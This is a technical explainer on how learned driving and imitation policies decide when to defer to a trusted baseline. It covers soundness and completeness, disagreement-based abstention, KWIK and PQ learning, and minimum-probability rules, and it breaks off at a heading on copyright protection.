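# When a learned policy should defer to a safe baseline: deferral rules and the data they need

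## What a deferral rule is and what it must achieve

In imitation learning, a machine learns a task from recordings of someone else doing it, by fitting a rule that reproduces the recorded choices. Engineers use this method for robots and self-driving cars largely because nobody has to write down the goal. But any set of recordings is finite, so the machine will eventually meet a situation where they don't determine what to do, and an ordinary learned rule will output an action anyway. A deferral rule is added to check, moment by moment, whether the learned behaviour should continue or give way to something that people already trust.

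A car that learned to drive from recordings made on dry roads may later encounter ice. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a car trained by ordinary imitation may attempt a normal turn in a blizzard and crash, while a car with a deferral rule would pull over.

An episode is one drive, divided into H steps. At each step the car is in a situation s (its position and speed, the state of the road) and takes an action a. A policy π gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The demonstrator π* is the policy that produced the recordings, here a human driver. A demonstration is one recorded episode. The learner picks its policy from a set of candidates called the policy class Π. The baseline is the trusted policy that takes over when the learned one abstains, and it may or may not be the demonstrator.

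The deferral rule is then a function of the history so far, s₁, a₁, …, sₕ, which the car evaluates just before it chooses its next action. Goel and colleagues write the moment of deferral as τ and set τ = H + 1 if the car finishes the drive without deferring. Since τ may depend only on what has already happened, the rule cannot use the skid to decide that the car should have deferred before it. The theory measures the car against the demonstrator without assuming that the demonstrator drives well, so a car that copies a mediocre driver perfectly counts as a success.

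### Why more dry-road data does not help

Where the test roads resemble the training roads, plain copying works better than its reputation suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove a bound for a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same situation. If the learner picks the policy in a class Π that makes the recorded actions most probable, then with probability 1 − δ it falls short of the demonstrator by at most 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of recorded episodes and R is the range of the total reward. The episode's length matters only if it makes R or Π larger, whereas the old worry was that small errors would pile up and make the loss grow with the square of the length.

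None of this carries over to ice. Suppose Π contains two policies that behave identically on dry roads, but on ice one slows well before a bend and the other takes it at the usual speed. Every dry recording fits both equally well, so no number of them can distinguish the two. Goel and colleagues make the general point that if the situations the demonstrator meets in training and in test do not overlap, even infinite labelled data cannot determine the right actions in the test. The same problem can arise when the situations partly overlap. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the expert's policy is unidentifiable in any context that can occur in the test but never occurs in the expert's data.

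A car can also lose the overlap with its training data without any change in the weather. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car learning to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, the driver's last action almost always predicts the next one, so the learner relies on it. One mistaken touch of the brake then leads to another, and the car ends up in situations the human never visited, with no examples of how to recover.

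Even a clever learner cannot guarantee few errors if it always guesses. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example in the simpler case of single yes-or-no classifications. If all the training data sit on one point, a learner that must guarantee few errors on arbitrary test points has to abstain on some of them.

### What happens after the policy abstains

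A policy that abstains chooses no action, but a car travelling at 60 km/h keeps moving. Papers on abstention differ in what happens next, and these differences matter more than readers might expect from the shared term.

Goel and colleagues' basic version ends the episode at τ and counts only the costs the car incurs before then, so it is safe only if standing still is harmless wherever the rule might fire. A robotaxi outage in Wuhan in spring 2026 is a counterexample. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped one evening, and some passengers were afraid to get out because they were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries. A later account on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes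 the halt to a lost connection with the company's servers, which triggered the cars' designed fallback, a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions.

The demonstrator can instead take over and continue the drive. Costs after the handover then count too (the section on handing over control mid-episode covers how to bound them). The demonstrator must be reachable in time, and the car must still be in a state from which a good driver can recover. A human who gets the wheel halfway through a skid may be unable to do anything useful. The first condition can also fail. In Wuhan, according to 凤凰网, one passenger sat on an elevated road for almost two hours while neither the SOS button nor the in-car phone brought effective help. Goel and colleagues' theory assumes prompt help.

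The remaining option is a fixed baseline, such as "slow down and pull over", which is always available. But it runs only in situations where the learned policy defers, so it has to work well in those, and good performance in ordinary conditions is weak evidence that it will. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that during flash floods in Atlanta in May 2026, a Waymo taxi tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.

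Some work requires less of the baseline. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), the baseline is whatever policy is already in use. The algorithm uses that policy wherever the learned one abstains, and aims to return the combination only if it can certify an improvement. Across more than 2,000 runs on synthetic data, the rate of wrongly certified policies stayed at or below 5%. The guarantee concerns harm relative to the existing policy, so if that policy performs very badly on ice, a combination that is no worse can still perform very badly there.

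### Soundness and completeness

Write M for the training environment (dry roads) and N for the test environment (ice). Goel and colleagues require two things of a policy π with stopping time τ:

- Completeness: the probability that τ ≤ H, when π drives in M, is at most ε.
- Soundness: the expected cost of π in N before τ, minus the expected cost of π* in N before τ, is at most ε.

The car seldom defers on the roads it learned from, and when it drives itself on ice, it does little worse than the human would have over the same stretch. Regret is how much worse it does.

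Either requirement alone is easy. A rule that fires at the first step leaves no costs to compare, so the regret is zero and the car never leaves the driveway. A rule that never fires has a stopping rate of zero and takes the icy bend at full speed. The Atlanta floods produced something like each in turn. AJC describes the same taxi driving into a flooded road at normal speed about 15 minutes after its trouble in the car park. Waymo's answer, as Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports, was to take the service off the road in six cities, which is the always-defer rule applied to a whole fleet. (And even always deferring is only as safe as the thing the car defers to.)

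Completeness limits how often the rule defers on dry roads, but not on ice. Goldwasser and colleagues, whose single-decision framework Goel and colleagues extend to whole episodes, explain that nobody can guarantee infrequent deferral on unfamiliar inputs, because frequent deferral may be the correct behaviour there. They show instead that the deferral rate in the test is at most the rate in training plus the total variation distance between the two distributions of inputs, which is the largest difference in probability that the two give to any event. If a rule defers on 1% of dry situations and the distance is 0.3, it defers on at most 31% of the new ones. If the distributions do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the bound rules out no deferral rate. For whole drives, Goel and colleagues have to add a further term, because the learned policy's own actions can steer the car away from the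 demonstrator's path before the rule defers.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also wants such guarantees outside driving. Its research agenda *Learning Theory* asks for principled methods that let AI agents abstain on unsafe or low-confidence items while keeping the overall regret to the human bounded. It also raises a problem that the driving example doesn't show. Items on which a model abstains drop out of its training, so the overseer may learn less from the hard cases.

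### How many demonstrations a finite class needs

Assume that the set of policies Π is finite, that every policy in it is deterministic, and that it contains the demonstrator's policy (an assumption called realizability). The learner discards every policy that contradicts a demonstration. We want to know how many demonstrations it needs before every remaining policy is nearly right.

Fix one bad policy, one that departs from the demonstrator in more than a fraction ε of situations. A randomly drawn demonstration fails to expose it with probability at most 1 − ε. For m independent demonstrations the probability that it survives them all is at most

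(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

There are at most |Π| bad policies, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |Π|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving gives

m = (log|Π| + log(1/δ)) / ε.

With about a million candidates (|Π| = 2²⁰), ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the logarithms are 13.86 and 3.00, and m is 1,686. With 95% confidence, every surviving policy then agrees with the demonstrator in at least 99% of situations. This guarantee is useful for deferral because it holds for all the survivors at once, and the simplest deferral rule compares them with one another.

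For a car, the natural unit is the whole drive. Moments within a drive depend on each other, so the learner cannot count them as separate draws, and an "error" becomes any departure from the demonstrator during the drive. Foster and colleagues show that although longer drives contain more information, they do not in general reduce the number of drives the learner needs, even when the class contains just two policies.

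The survival argument also limits false alarms. A deferral rule that would fire on more than a fraction ε of the demonstrator's dry drives would probably fire on at least one of the m recorded ones. Goel and colleagues prove completeness this way. They replace |Π| with a larger count because the proof has to cover every stopping rule their algorithm could build.

The bound depends only on the logarithm of the class size, so squaring the number of candidates to 2⁴⁰ raises the requirement to only about 3,100 demonstrations. A neural network with a million 16-bit weights, however, gives a class of 2^16,000,000 policies, for which the bound is about 1.1 billion demonstrations. That many are sufficient, but real networks may need far fewer, and the bound does not explain why.

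Realizability is the shakier assumption. If the human driver reacts to something that no policy in Π can represent, the demonstrations may eventually eliminate every candidate, or leave only ones that are wrong elsewhere. Goel and colleagues have a variant for this case, but its error includes a term of order √Δ that no amount of data removes. Here Δ is the chance that the best policy in the class departs from the demonstrator at some point in a drive (in training or in test, whichever is larger). If that chance is 1%, the term is about 10%, before constants. Throughout, ε is a fraction of dry situations only, so the policy that takes the icy bend at full speed has an ε of zero and is certain to remain a candidate after all 1,700 demonstrations.

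### Measuring how far apart two policies are

Elimination by contradiction works only for deterministic policies. Suppose that at a yellow light the demonstrator brakes with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1. Then no single observation rules out a policy that brakes half the time. The learner needs a distance between probability distributions, and different results use different distances. In the table, p is the demonstrator's policy and q is the rival policy compared with it. One rival brakes with probability 0.5, and the other always brakes.

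| Quantity | Definition | Rival brakes half the time | Rival always brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | ½ Σ \|p − q\| | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 1 − Σ √(pq) | 0.106 | 0.051 |
| KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from p to q | Σ p·log(p/q) | 0.368 | infinite |
| Largest likelihood ratio | max p/q | 1.8 | infinite |

Each sum runs over the two actions. The rival that always brakes is closer to the demonstrator than the other rival by the first two measures, but infinitely far away by the last two, because it gives probability zero to an action the demonstrator sometimes takes. KL divergence and the likelihood ratio also depend on the order of their arguments. For the rival that brakes half the time, swapping p and q changes them to 0.511 and 5.

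Total variation is the easiest to turn into a statement about harm. If costs lie between 0 and 1, two policies at total variation 0.4 differ in expected cost by at most 0.4 on that decision. Squared Hellinger distance is easier to learn from data. The sum Σ√(pq) multiplies over independent observations, so for the half-time braker it falls from 0.894 after one yellow light to about 0.107 after twenty, when the two policies are fairly easy to tell apart. Foster and colleagues prefer squared Hellinger distance to KL divergence because it stays bounded where the logarithm in KL diverges. They define it without the factor of one half implicit in the table, so their numbers are twice as large. In the table's units, their theorem bounds the distance between the best-fitting policy and the demonstrator over whole episodes by log(|Π|/δ)/n, with probability 1 − δ. For the million-policy class, 1,686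 demonstrations again give a bound of 0.01.

The guarantee weakens when converted back to total variation. Total variation is at most √2 times the (unsquared) Hellinger distance, so a squared distance of 0.01 guarantees only a total variation of about 0.14. Guaranteeing a total variation of 0.01 through this bound takes roughly 337,000 demonstrations, which suggests how much more data stochastic demonstrators can require.

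The largest likelihood ratio is most useful for comparing situations rather than actions. Spencer and colleagues divide the probability that the learned policy reaches a situation by the probability that the demonstrator does, then check whether the largest such ratio is finite. The same calculation applies to a change in weather. If 1% of the recorded driving was on ice and half of the new driving is, the ratio for ice is 50, and the demonstrations contain at least some examples of how to drive on it. If none of the recorded driving was on ice, the ratio is infinite.

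## Deferring when the policies that fit the data disagree

The policy that takes the icy bend at full speed and the demonstrator's own policy both fit every dry-road demonstration, but they give different actions on ice. A car that keeps every policy consistent with its data can therefore detect the gap in that data by comparing those policies.

Start with single decisions, so that a demonstration is one situation together with the action the demonstrator took in it, and let every policy be deterministic. The version space V is the set of policies in Π that match all m demonstrations. Its disagreement region is the set of situations where at least two of them give different actions:

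DIS(V) = {s : π(s) ≠ π′(s) for some π, π′ in V}.

The rule is to pick any policy in V, let it act outside the disagreement region DIS(V), and defer inside it. Under realizability, this rule never errs. The demonstrator's policy π* matches its own demonstrations, so it belongs to V, and every policy in V therefore takes the same action as π* outside DIS(V).

This argument holds with certainty wherever the situations come from, so it applies on ice as well as on dry roads. More data only makes deferrals rarer. But the argument requires realizability, since without it the policies that fit the data may all agree on the wrong action. This problem is worse when the class is small, because a class with only one policy can never produce a disagreement that triggers deferral.

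### From reliable learning to perfect selective classification

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, defined a learner that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". It must never misclassify, and with probability 1 − δ it must answer "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of cases. They wanted it to learn logical formulas that are too complicated to learn from examples alone, so they added a teacher who breaks the formula into simple parts and teaches one part at a time. For each part, the learner keeps a list of all the simple formulas that still fit. In later lessons it uses an example only if the formulas within each earlier list agree about it, so that uncertainty about one part cannot cause errors in the next. In their example, the American tax definition of a dependent, the learner may answer "I don't know" about an underage great-great-great-granddaughter,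 but it will not misclassify her.

Without the teacher, learning even rectangles with no errors at all can take exponentially many examples, even when the training and test cases come from the same uniform distribution. Kivinen showed this in 1990, according to Goldwasser and colleagues.

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) define a rule's coverage as the probability that it acts. They prove that the unanimity rule above has the highest possible coverage for a rule that never errs. If another rule acts where two surviving policies disagree, its action contradicts at least one of them. That policy could have been the demonstrator's, since the data would have looked the same, and the action would then have been an error. A better confidence score therefore can't increase coverage unless the designer gives up certainty or assumes something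 more.

For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage is at least

1 − (|Π|·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The proof follows the survival argument for a single bad policy, but counts sets of policies instead. A set is bad if its members disagree in more than a fraction ε of situations. A demonstration in any of those situations eliminates at least one member, so the whole set survives m demonstrations with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are up to 2^|Π| sets to rule out, so the bound contains log(2^|Π|) = |Π|·ln 2 instead of log|Π|. For the class of about a million policies, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the number of demonstrations required rises from 1,686 to about 72.7 million.

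El-Yaniv and Wiener construct finite classes for which the factor |Π| is necessary, up to constants. For infinite classes the coverage can be zero. In their example, the classifiers are straight lines and the situations are drawn from two arcs that bulge towards each other, like the two halves of ")(", with the true line running between them. For any two neighbouring sample points on an arc, some other line cuts off the stretch of arc between them without touching either point, so every new situation is in dispute, however many demonstrations the learner has.

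Checking for disagreement can still be easy when the class is infinite, because the learner doesn't have to list the version space. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener add the new situation to the data with one label, test whether a line still separates the two groups, and repeat with the opposite label. If a line separates them both times, classifiers that fit the data disagree about the new situation, and the rule defers.

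### Why thresholds are easy and lone exceptions are hard

Suppose the car only has to decide whether to brake for an obstacle at distance x, where x is uniform between 0 and 1. The demonstrator brakes whenever x is at most some threshold t, and Π contains every possible threshold. The surviving thresholds lie between the farthest distance at which the driver braked and the nearest at which the driver carried on, and only that gap is in dispute. The m sampled distances cut the line into m + 1 pieces of average length 1/(m + 1), but a long piece is more likely to contain t than a short one. The expected length of the disputed piece is

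(2 − t^(m+1) − (1 − t)^(m+1)) / (m + 1),

which is about 2/(m + 1) unless t is very close to an end. After 199 demonstrations the rule defers in about 1% of situations, even though the class is infinite.

Suppose there are a million distinct situations, all equally likely. One policy always drives on, and every other policy brakes in a single situation of its own and drives on everywhere else. If the demonstrator always drives on, each demonstration rules out only the policy that brakes in that situation, so the remaining policies still disagree about every unseen situation. After 1,686 demonstrations the rule still defers in 99.8% of situations, and it takes about 4.6 million to bring that down to 1%. Each remaining policy is wrong in at most one situation in a million, but their errors fall in different situations, and the disagreement region includes all of them.

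The two examples have the same VC dimension, the usual measure of a class, but different star numbers. The VC dimension, written d, is the largest number of situations in which a class can produce every possible pattern of actions, and it is 1 for both. *Localization of VC Classes* (Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke, 2016) defines the star number, roughly, as the largest number σ of situations for which some policy in the class has σ rivals, each departing from it in exactly one of those situations, with a different situation for each rival. A threshold has only two such rivals, one on each side, because moving it past a second point also moves it past the first. The class of lone exceptions has a star number of one million.

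The expected size of the disagreement region after m demonstrations is at most σ/(m + 1), a bound that goes back to *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015). Suppose we draw m + 1 demonstrations and hide one at random. The chance that the hidden one lands in the disagreement region of the others equals the expected size of that region after m demonstrations. It lands there only if some policy fits all the others but fails on the hidden one. Demonstrations with this property, each paired with a policy that fails on it alone, form the pattern that defines the star number, so at most σ of the m + 1 demonstrations can have it.

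The star number describes the worst distribution of situations, and the actual distribution may be easier. El-Yaniv and Wiener instead use the size of the smallest subset of the demonstrations that leaves the same version space as the full set. (The same quantity matters in active learning, where many methods use the disagreement region to choose which labels to request, according to *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014).) Linear classifiers have an infinite star number, but if the situations come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, the size of this subset grows only like (log m)^k, where m is the number of demonstrations and k is the number of features, and the coverage tends to 1. This is encouraging for two or three features, but with ten features and a million demonstrations, (log m)^k is about 250 billion, so the bound doesn't guarantee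 any coverage.

### Deferring to a demonstrator who answers

So far, the learner has collected all its data before acting. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, let it learn while acting. Situations arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. The learner either acts or replies "I don't know", and after each such reply it sees what the demonstrator would have done. The probability that it takes any wrong action during the run must be at most δ, and the aim is to keep the number of deferrals small.

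For a finite class Π of deterministic policies, the unanimity rule defers at most |Π| − 1 times and never errs. It defers only when two policies that still fit the data disagree, so the demonstrator's answer rules out at least one of them. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar owner who wants to predict whether a fight will break out. One patron starts fights and another, if present, prevents them, but the owner doesn't know who they are. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so 89 deferrals are enough, whereas memorising the outcome for every group could take 1,024.

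This guarantee holds for any order of situations, so it still applies when the road changes suddenly from dry to icy, even if the car's own choice of route led it there. But the baseline has to be the demonstrator, in this case the driver. If the car instead pulls over when the policies that fit its data disagree, it gets no data on what the driver would have done, and the policies will disagree again at the next icy bend.

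The number of deferrals can also be very large. A learner that may guess can follow the majority of the surviving policies, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them. With 2²⁰ policies, it makes at most 20 mistakes, whereas a learner that must never be wrong may defer as many as 1,048,575 times. The class of lone exceptions comes close to this worst case. Li and colleagues give a less contrived example, in which the rule to be learned is a conjunction of some of n yes-or-no features ("brake if it is wet and dark and the road bends"). A learner that guesses can make at most n + 1 mistakes there, while one that never guesses may defer on the order of 2^(n/2) times. Other classes need far fewer deferrals. If the unknown quantity is a weighted sum of n features, observed without noise, the learner can compute the answer whenever the new case is a linear combination of earlier ones, so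 n deferrals suffice even though the class is infinite.

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, bounds the number of deferrals when the learner may make a few mistakes, for finite classes with two possible actions. To allow one mistake, the learner counts how many surviving policies favour each action. If the minority has fewer than √|Π| policies, the learner takes the majority's action, and otherwise it defers. Each deferral eliminates at least √|Π| policies, so there can be at most √|Π| such deferrals. If the learner acts wrongly, fewer than √|Π| policies survive, and it can then switch to the unanimity rule, which defers fewer than √|Π| more times. The bound on total deferrals is about 2,048 for the million-policy class, and adjusting the cut-off along the way reduces it to about 1,448. With k mistakes the bound is (k + 1)·|Π|^(1/(k+1)), which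 is 128 for the same class with three mistakes.

These are enormous savings, but it's doubtful how many of them a car could use. With lone exceptions, one permitted mistake removes the need to defer at all, because the learner can drive on until it turns out to be wrong. That one mistake is a failure to brake in the only situation where the driver would have braked. Sayedi and colleagues also assume that the learner finds out the right action after every step, including the steps where it acted, which a car on its own usually doesn't. And their count treats all mistakes alike. (Where a deferral has a known price, outcome data allow a finer comparison, as the section on such data explains.)

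### Using unlabelled test cases to choose which disagreements matter

Goldwasser and colleagues also accept some errors, but they let the learner look at the test situations before it decides where to defer. The learner has m demonstrations from a training distribution P and m situations from a test distribution Q, without the demonstrator's actions. For a car, these could be dashcam footage of winter roads with no record of the pedals. It outputs a policy h and a region in which h acts. In PQ learning, as they call this task, the fraction of P on which the learner defers plus the fraction of Q on which it acts wrongly must be at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Their algorithm, Rejectron, handles two possible actions and works like this:

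1. Choose a policy h that fits all the demonstrations.
2. Among the other policies that fit all the demonstrations, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most test situations in which h would still act.
3. If they disagree on at most a fraction ε of all the test situations, stop.
4. Otherwise, defer from now on wherever c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

In the class of lone exceptions, let h be the policy that always drives on. If a rival policy brakes in one unseen situation, Rejectron defers there only if that situation makes up more than a fraction ε of the test cases. The unanimity rule would defer in every such situation, however rare. If the demonstrator brakes in an unseen situation where Rejectron does not defer, the resulting errors affect at most a fraction ε of the test cases.

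For any class, the same reasoning shows that h differs from π* on at most a fraction ε of the test situations in which it still acts. Otherwise, π* would have been an eligible rival in step 2, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and the final deferral region depends on fewer than 1/ε rivals. These rivals all agree with h on every recorded training situation, so the region contains none of those situations. A region built from so few comparisons that contains no recorded situations is unlikely to contain many fresh ones from P. Goldwasser and colleagues bound the fraction of situations from P that fall in the region by a quantity of order d/(εm), up to logarithmic factors.

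A smaller ε therefore means fewer errors and more deferrals. Balancing the two gives

ε* = √(8d·ln(2m)/m) + 8·ln(16/δ)/m,

and with probability 1 − δ Rejectron defers on at most a fraction ε* of P and errs on at most 2ε* of Q. A class of 2²⁰ policies has a VC dimension of at most 20, so about 29 million demonstrations, with as many unlabelled test situations, bring ε* down to 1%. The unanimity rule's bound for 1% deferral was 72.7 million, which is not dramatically worse. But if the class grows to 2⁴⁰ policies, Rejectron's requirement only doubles, to about 60 million, while the other rises to about 76 trillion.

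Here, the number of demonstrations needed is on the order of d/ε², compared with d/ε for ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled test data. This can happen when the demonstrator makes an exception in a single rare situation. Take 10,000 demonstrations and 100 rare situations, each of which makes up 1/10,000 of the training distribution and 1/100 of the test distribution. About 37 of them never appear in the demonstrations. If the policy acts in all 37 and the exception is among them, it errs on 1% of the test cases. Deferring in all 37 instead means deferring on 0.37% of the training distribution. More unlabelled test data doesn't help, because it contains no actions. With four times as many demonstrations and 200 rare situations, each making up 1/40,000 of the training distribution and 1/200 of the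 test distribution, both percentages only halve.

Rejectron's deferral rate in training also limits some of its deferrals in the test. For situations that are at most Λ times as common in the test as in training, deferrals make up a share of the test distribution no larger than Λ times the training rate. In the earlier example, ice was 50 times as common in the test as in training, so with a training rate of 0.1%, Rejectron defers on that ice in at most 5% of test cases.

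Rejectron's guarantee holds only on average over Q, whereas the unanimity rule's held for every situation. If icy bends make up less than a fraction ε of the winter footage, Rejectron may let the car take them at full speed. The designer would have to set ε no higher than the frequency of the rarest dangerous situation, and the amount of data needed grows with 1/ε². The designer also needs the footage before the car relies on the rule, so the rule cannot protect the car on the first icy night. The test cases need not be random, however. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a test set chosen by an adversary who knows h and the algorithm, provided that the learner sees the whole set before choosing where to defer. If the adversary finds a case that h gets wrong and repeats it a thousand times, the repetition makes the error visible in step 2.

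Realizability also matters here. If the best policy in the class differs from the demonstrator in a fraction η of both training and test situations, no algorithm can guarantee that the error and the deferral rate both stay below √(η/8). For η = 1%, this threshold is about 3.5%.

### The cost of computing the rule

Goldwasser and colleagues carry out step 2 of Rejectron by ordinary fitting, without searching the whole version space. They label each training situation with h's action and copy it m + 1 times. For each test situation in which h still acts, they use the opposite action as the label. They then run a standard learning program to find the policy with the fewest errors on the combined data. Because of the copies, contradicting a demonstration would add more errors than it could avoid elsewhere, so the program returns the rival that step 2 requires. Each round needs only one run of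 the program.

Finding the policy with the fewest errors is NP-hard even for very simple classes, as Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. A better algorithm cannot avoid the difficulty entirely. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) proved that PQ learning is computationally equivalent to reliable agnostic learning, in which the learner may abstain but must almost never be wrong when it answers, even if no policy in the class fits the data. For conjunctions, reliable agnostic learning is at least as hard as ordinary learning of DNF formulas (conjunctions joined by "or"), for which nobody has found an efficient algorithm despite decades of trying.

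Klivans and colleagues show that a cruder form of deferral, a single decision to accept or reject the whole test set, is also computationally hard without assumptions about the training distribution. They turn any efficient method for this crude task into an efficient PQ learner, and PQ learning is hard. When the crude method rejects a test set, it has in effect distinguished the test sample from the training sample, and from this they extract a weak test that works on single situations. They combine many weak tests to divide the situations into regions. The learner can use the crude method's policy in regions where that method accepts, and it defers in regions that contain almost only test cases. In regions that contain almost only training cases, an error hardly affects test performance.

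There are two known ways around this. One, from Klivans and colleagues, is to let the learner, before it sees the test set, ask for the correct answer in situations it chooses. For linear classifiers, this gives an efficient algorithm with no assumptions about either distribution. The other is to assume that the training distribution has a convenient form. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) handles linear classifiers with Gaussian training data, in a time that grows as the number of features raised to a power of order log(1/ε). Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, treat DNF formulas whose yes-or-no features behave like independent fair coin flips in training. For a formula of size s, they reduce the exponent from roughly √s to roughly (log s)². Among cases to which the learned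 policy gives the same answer, their algorithm looks for a simple polynomial of the features that takes much larger values on the test cases than on the training cases. It defers where the polynomial is large, then searches again. The test distribution can be anything, but features recorded on real roads don't behave like independent coin flips, so the speed-up, as it stands, doesn't apply to driving data.

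In their experiments, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on eight lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a set in which half the images were upper-case. As a shortcut, instead of searching for rivals, they trained a second model to tell training images from test images and deferred wherever it was confident that an image came from the test set. With a suitable cut-off, both the error on the test set and the deferral rate on ordinary letters were low. The shortcut also worked when half the test set consisted of near-copies of images that the classifier got wrong. SelectiveNet, an established method that decides where to abstain without looking at test cases, did very well on the upper-case letters but failed on the near-copies. The theorems do not cover the shortcut, and it can defer too much. A car that used it might hand over control on a road that merely looks unfamiliar,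 even if every surviving policy would take the same action there.

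## How the divergence between policies sets the abstention probability

The unanimity rule assumes that each policy picks a single action. In the yellow-light example, the demonstrator brakes with probability 0.9 and a rival policy with probability 0.5, so a car that deferred whenever the policies differed would hand over control every time. It makes more sense to defer with a probability equal to a distance between the candidate policies, so that the car rarely defers when they are close.

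### Taking the smallest probability

Suppose that k candidate policies π₁, …, πₖ remain and that one of them is the demonstrator's, though the car can't tell which. In situation s, the pointwise-minimum rule takes each action a with probability

minᵢ πᵢ(a | s)

and abstains with the probability left over. In the yellow-light example it brakes with probability 0.5, drives on with probability 0.1 and abstains with probability 0.4. The sum of the minima, here 0.6, is the overlap of the candidates.

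To follow the rule, the car draws an action a from π₁ and carries it out with probability minᵢ πᵢ(a | s) / π₁(a | s). Otherwise it abstains. If every candidate is deterministic, this ratio is 1 when they all agree and 0 when they don't, so the rule reduces to the unanimity rule.

Because the demonstrator's policy is one of the candidates, the car never takes any action, including a harmful one, more often than the demonstrator would. As with the unanimity rule, this holds on any road, and the designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

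With two candidate policies p and q, the abstention probability equals their total variation distance. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their absolute difference, so the minima over all actions add up to 1 − ½ Σ|p − q|, and the remaining ½ Σ|p − q| is the probability of abstaining. In the yellow-light example, the distance and the abstention probability are both 0.4. The minimum rule replaces the extra harm that the rival policy could cause with an equal probability of abstaining.

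With several candidates, the abstention probability is at most the sum of the distances from any one of them, say π₁, to each of the others. This is because the amount by which π₁ exceeds the minimum probability for an action is the most it exceeds any other candidate, which is at most the sum of the amounts by which it exceeds each of them. If there are only two actions, the abstention probability is the difference between the highest and lowest braking probabilities. Candidates that brake with probability 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 therefore abstain with probability 0.4, while the bound computed from the first candidate is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

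No rule with the same guarantee can abstain less often. A rule that takes some action more often than one of the candidates does loses the guarantee, because that candidate may be the demonstrator's policy and that action may be the one that causes a crash. A rule that keeps the guarantee must therefore give each action at most the smallest probability any candidate gives it, so its total probability of acting is at most the sum of these minimums, which is the overlap.

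The guarantee also holds for whole drives if the car applies the rule at every step and stops for good the first time it abstains. The probability of any stretch of driving is the product of the probabilities of the car's actions and the road's responses. The response probabilities are the same whoever is driving, and each of the car's action probabilities is at most the demonstrator's, so the car produces every stretch at most as often as the demonstrator would. If costs are never negative, the car's expected cost before stopping is at most the demonstrator's expected cost for the whole drive, on any road. The weakness is that the car may not finish the drive, since it has a new chance of stopping at every step.

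### How much data keeps the overlap high

For stochastic policies, Goel and colleagues keep every policy whose average log-loss on the demonstrations (minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the recorded actions) is within γ of the lowest in the class. They set

γ = (log|Π| + log(2/δ)) / m

and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the demonstrator's policy survives and every survivor lies within squared Hellinger distance 1.5γ of it.

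The proof divides the probability that a policy π gives to all the recorded actions by the probability that the demonstrator's policy gives them. The expected value of this ratio is at most 1, so the ratio exceeds 2|Π|/δ with probability at most δ/(2|Π|). The chance that it exceeds this threshold for any of the |Π| policies in the class is therefore at most δ/2. Taking the logarithm of the threshold and dividing by m gives γ. To show that distant policies drop out, Goel and colleagues use the square root of the ratio. Its expected value is at most (1 − D²)^m, where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between π and the demonstrator's policy, so a distant policy is as unlikely to survive as a bad deterministic policy was in the earlier argument.

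Two survivors can differ from the demonstrator's policy in opposite directions, so they are only guaranteed to be within 6γ of each other in squared Hellinger distance, and therefore within √(12γ) in total variation. For the class of about a million policies, with δ = 0.05 and 1,686 single-decision demonstrations, γ is 0.0104 and the total variation bound is 0.35. A rule that compares two survivors therefore abstains in at most 35% of situations like those in the demonstrations. Lowering that guarantee to 1% requires about 2.1 million demonstrations. If the policies were deterministic, 1,686 demonstrations would ensure that any two survivors disagree in at most 2% of situations.

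*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) notes that Hellinger distance and total variation match only up to a quadratic factor, so a better proof would not remove the square root. Suppose one policy brakes at a yellow light with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.6. Their total variation distance is 0.1, but their squared Hellinger distance is only about 0.005. The learner needs to see a few hundred yellow lights to tell the policies apart reliably, and until then the car abstains at one yellow light in ten.

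These bounds apply to pairs of policies, and the overlap among all policies in the version space can be far smaller. In the class of lone exceptions, the surviving policies have no overlap in any situation that the demonstrations missed. A usable rule therefore has to compare a few well-chosen policies. On ice, the data don't bound the overlap even for a pair. It may be zero, in which case the car always abstains, as it should.

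### The origin of the rule in copyright protection

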